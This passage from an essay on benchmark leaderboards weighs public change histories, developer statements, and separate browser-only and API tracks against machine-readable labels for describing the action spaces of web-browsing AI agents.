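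A labeler should also keep a public history of changes. In the collection that Batzner and colleagues maintain, nobody can rewrite an accepted record, and corrections and retractions appear separately. The collection also keeps conflicting results. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another, and both records remain. If a developer later shows that an "undisclosed" agent had only browser actions, readers should be able to see the old label, the new one and the reason for the change.

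A developer's reply should count as evidence, but the label should identify it as the developer's statement. Developers know things that no file contains, but they also have an interest in making their agent look good.

### Separate tracks or labels

The more drastic alternative is to rank browser-only and API agents in separate tracks. Most readers probably look only at the ranking, and separate tracks would keep them from comparing agents with different action spaces. Tracks would also give developers a reason to disclose their agents' action spaces, because an agent could not be ranked without that information.

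The old entries, however, provide little information for sorting them into tracks. The API track would contain only one of the 14 entries examined in detail above, and the two highest-scoring agents in Steel.dev's table, WebTactix and OpAgent, could not be assigned to any track. Putting them in the browser-only track would be a guess, and leaving them out would penalize their developers for omitting information that nobody had requested.

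Separate tracks would also need rules for whether SkillWeaver's browser scripts belong with clicks or with APIs, and whether an agent may open an API address with `goto`. Even then, SteP, which has written advice about the sites, would compete in the same track as agents without it. Dividing the tracks again by site knowledge would produce four, several of them nearly empty.

Labels can describe these cases without forcing a decision, but they are harder to keep consistent. EvalEval's *Review summary*, from July 2026, collects comments on the format that Batzner and colleagues developed. One reviewer noticed that people who hadn't used a standard package filled in the evaluation software field in many different ways. The reviewers also disagreed about whether such entries should say "custom" or "unknown", which mean different things. A fixed list of choices with one optional text field would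 avoid most of these problems.

Readers can also ignore labels, as happened with the note on SteP's plans, and labels can be lost in copying, as the note on the hybrid agent's APIs was. Labels in separate, machine-readable fields are less likely to be lost this way than remarks in a notes column. Steel.dev already lets readers filter its table by model size and openness. A filter for action space would give readers most of the benefit of a separate track, and entries with undisclosed action spaces could stay in the main table.

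Labels are therefore the better choice for the old entries. A browser-only track would make sense for new entries if the organizers could verify that agents used only the browser, for example by running each agent on a machine that can reach the websites only through the recorded browser. That would use the organizers' computing time and exclude companies unwilling to hand over their agents. Without such a check, the track would depend on the developers' word, as labels do.
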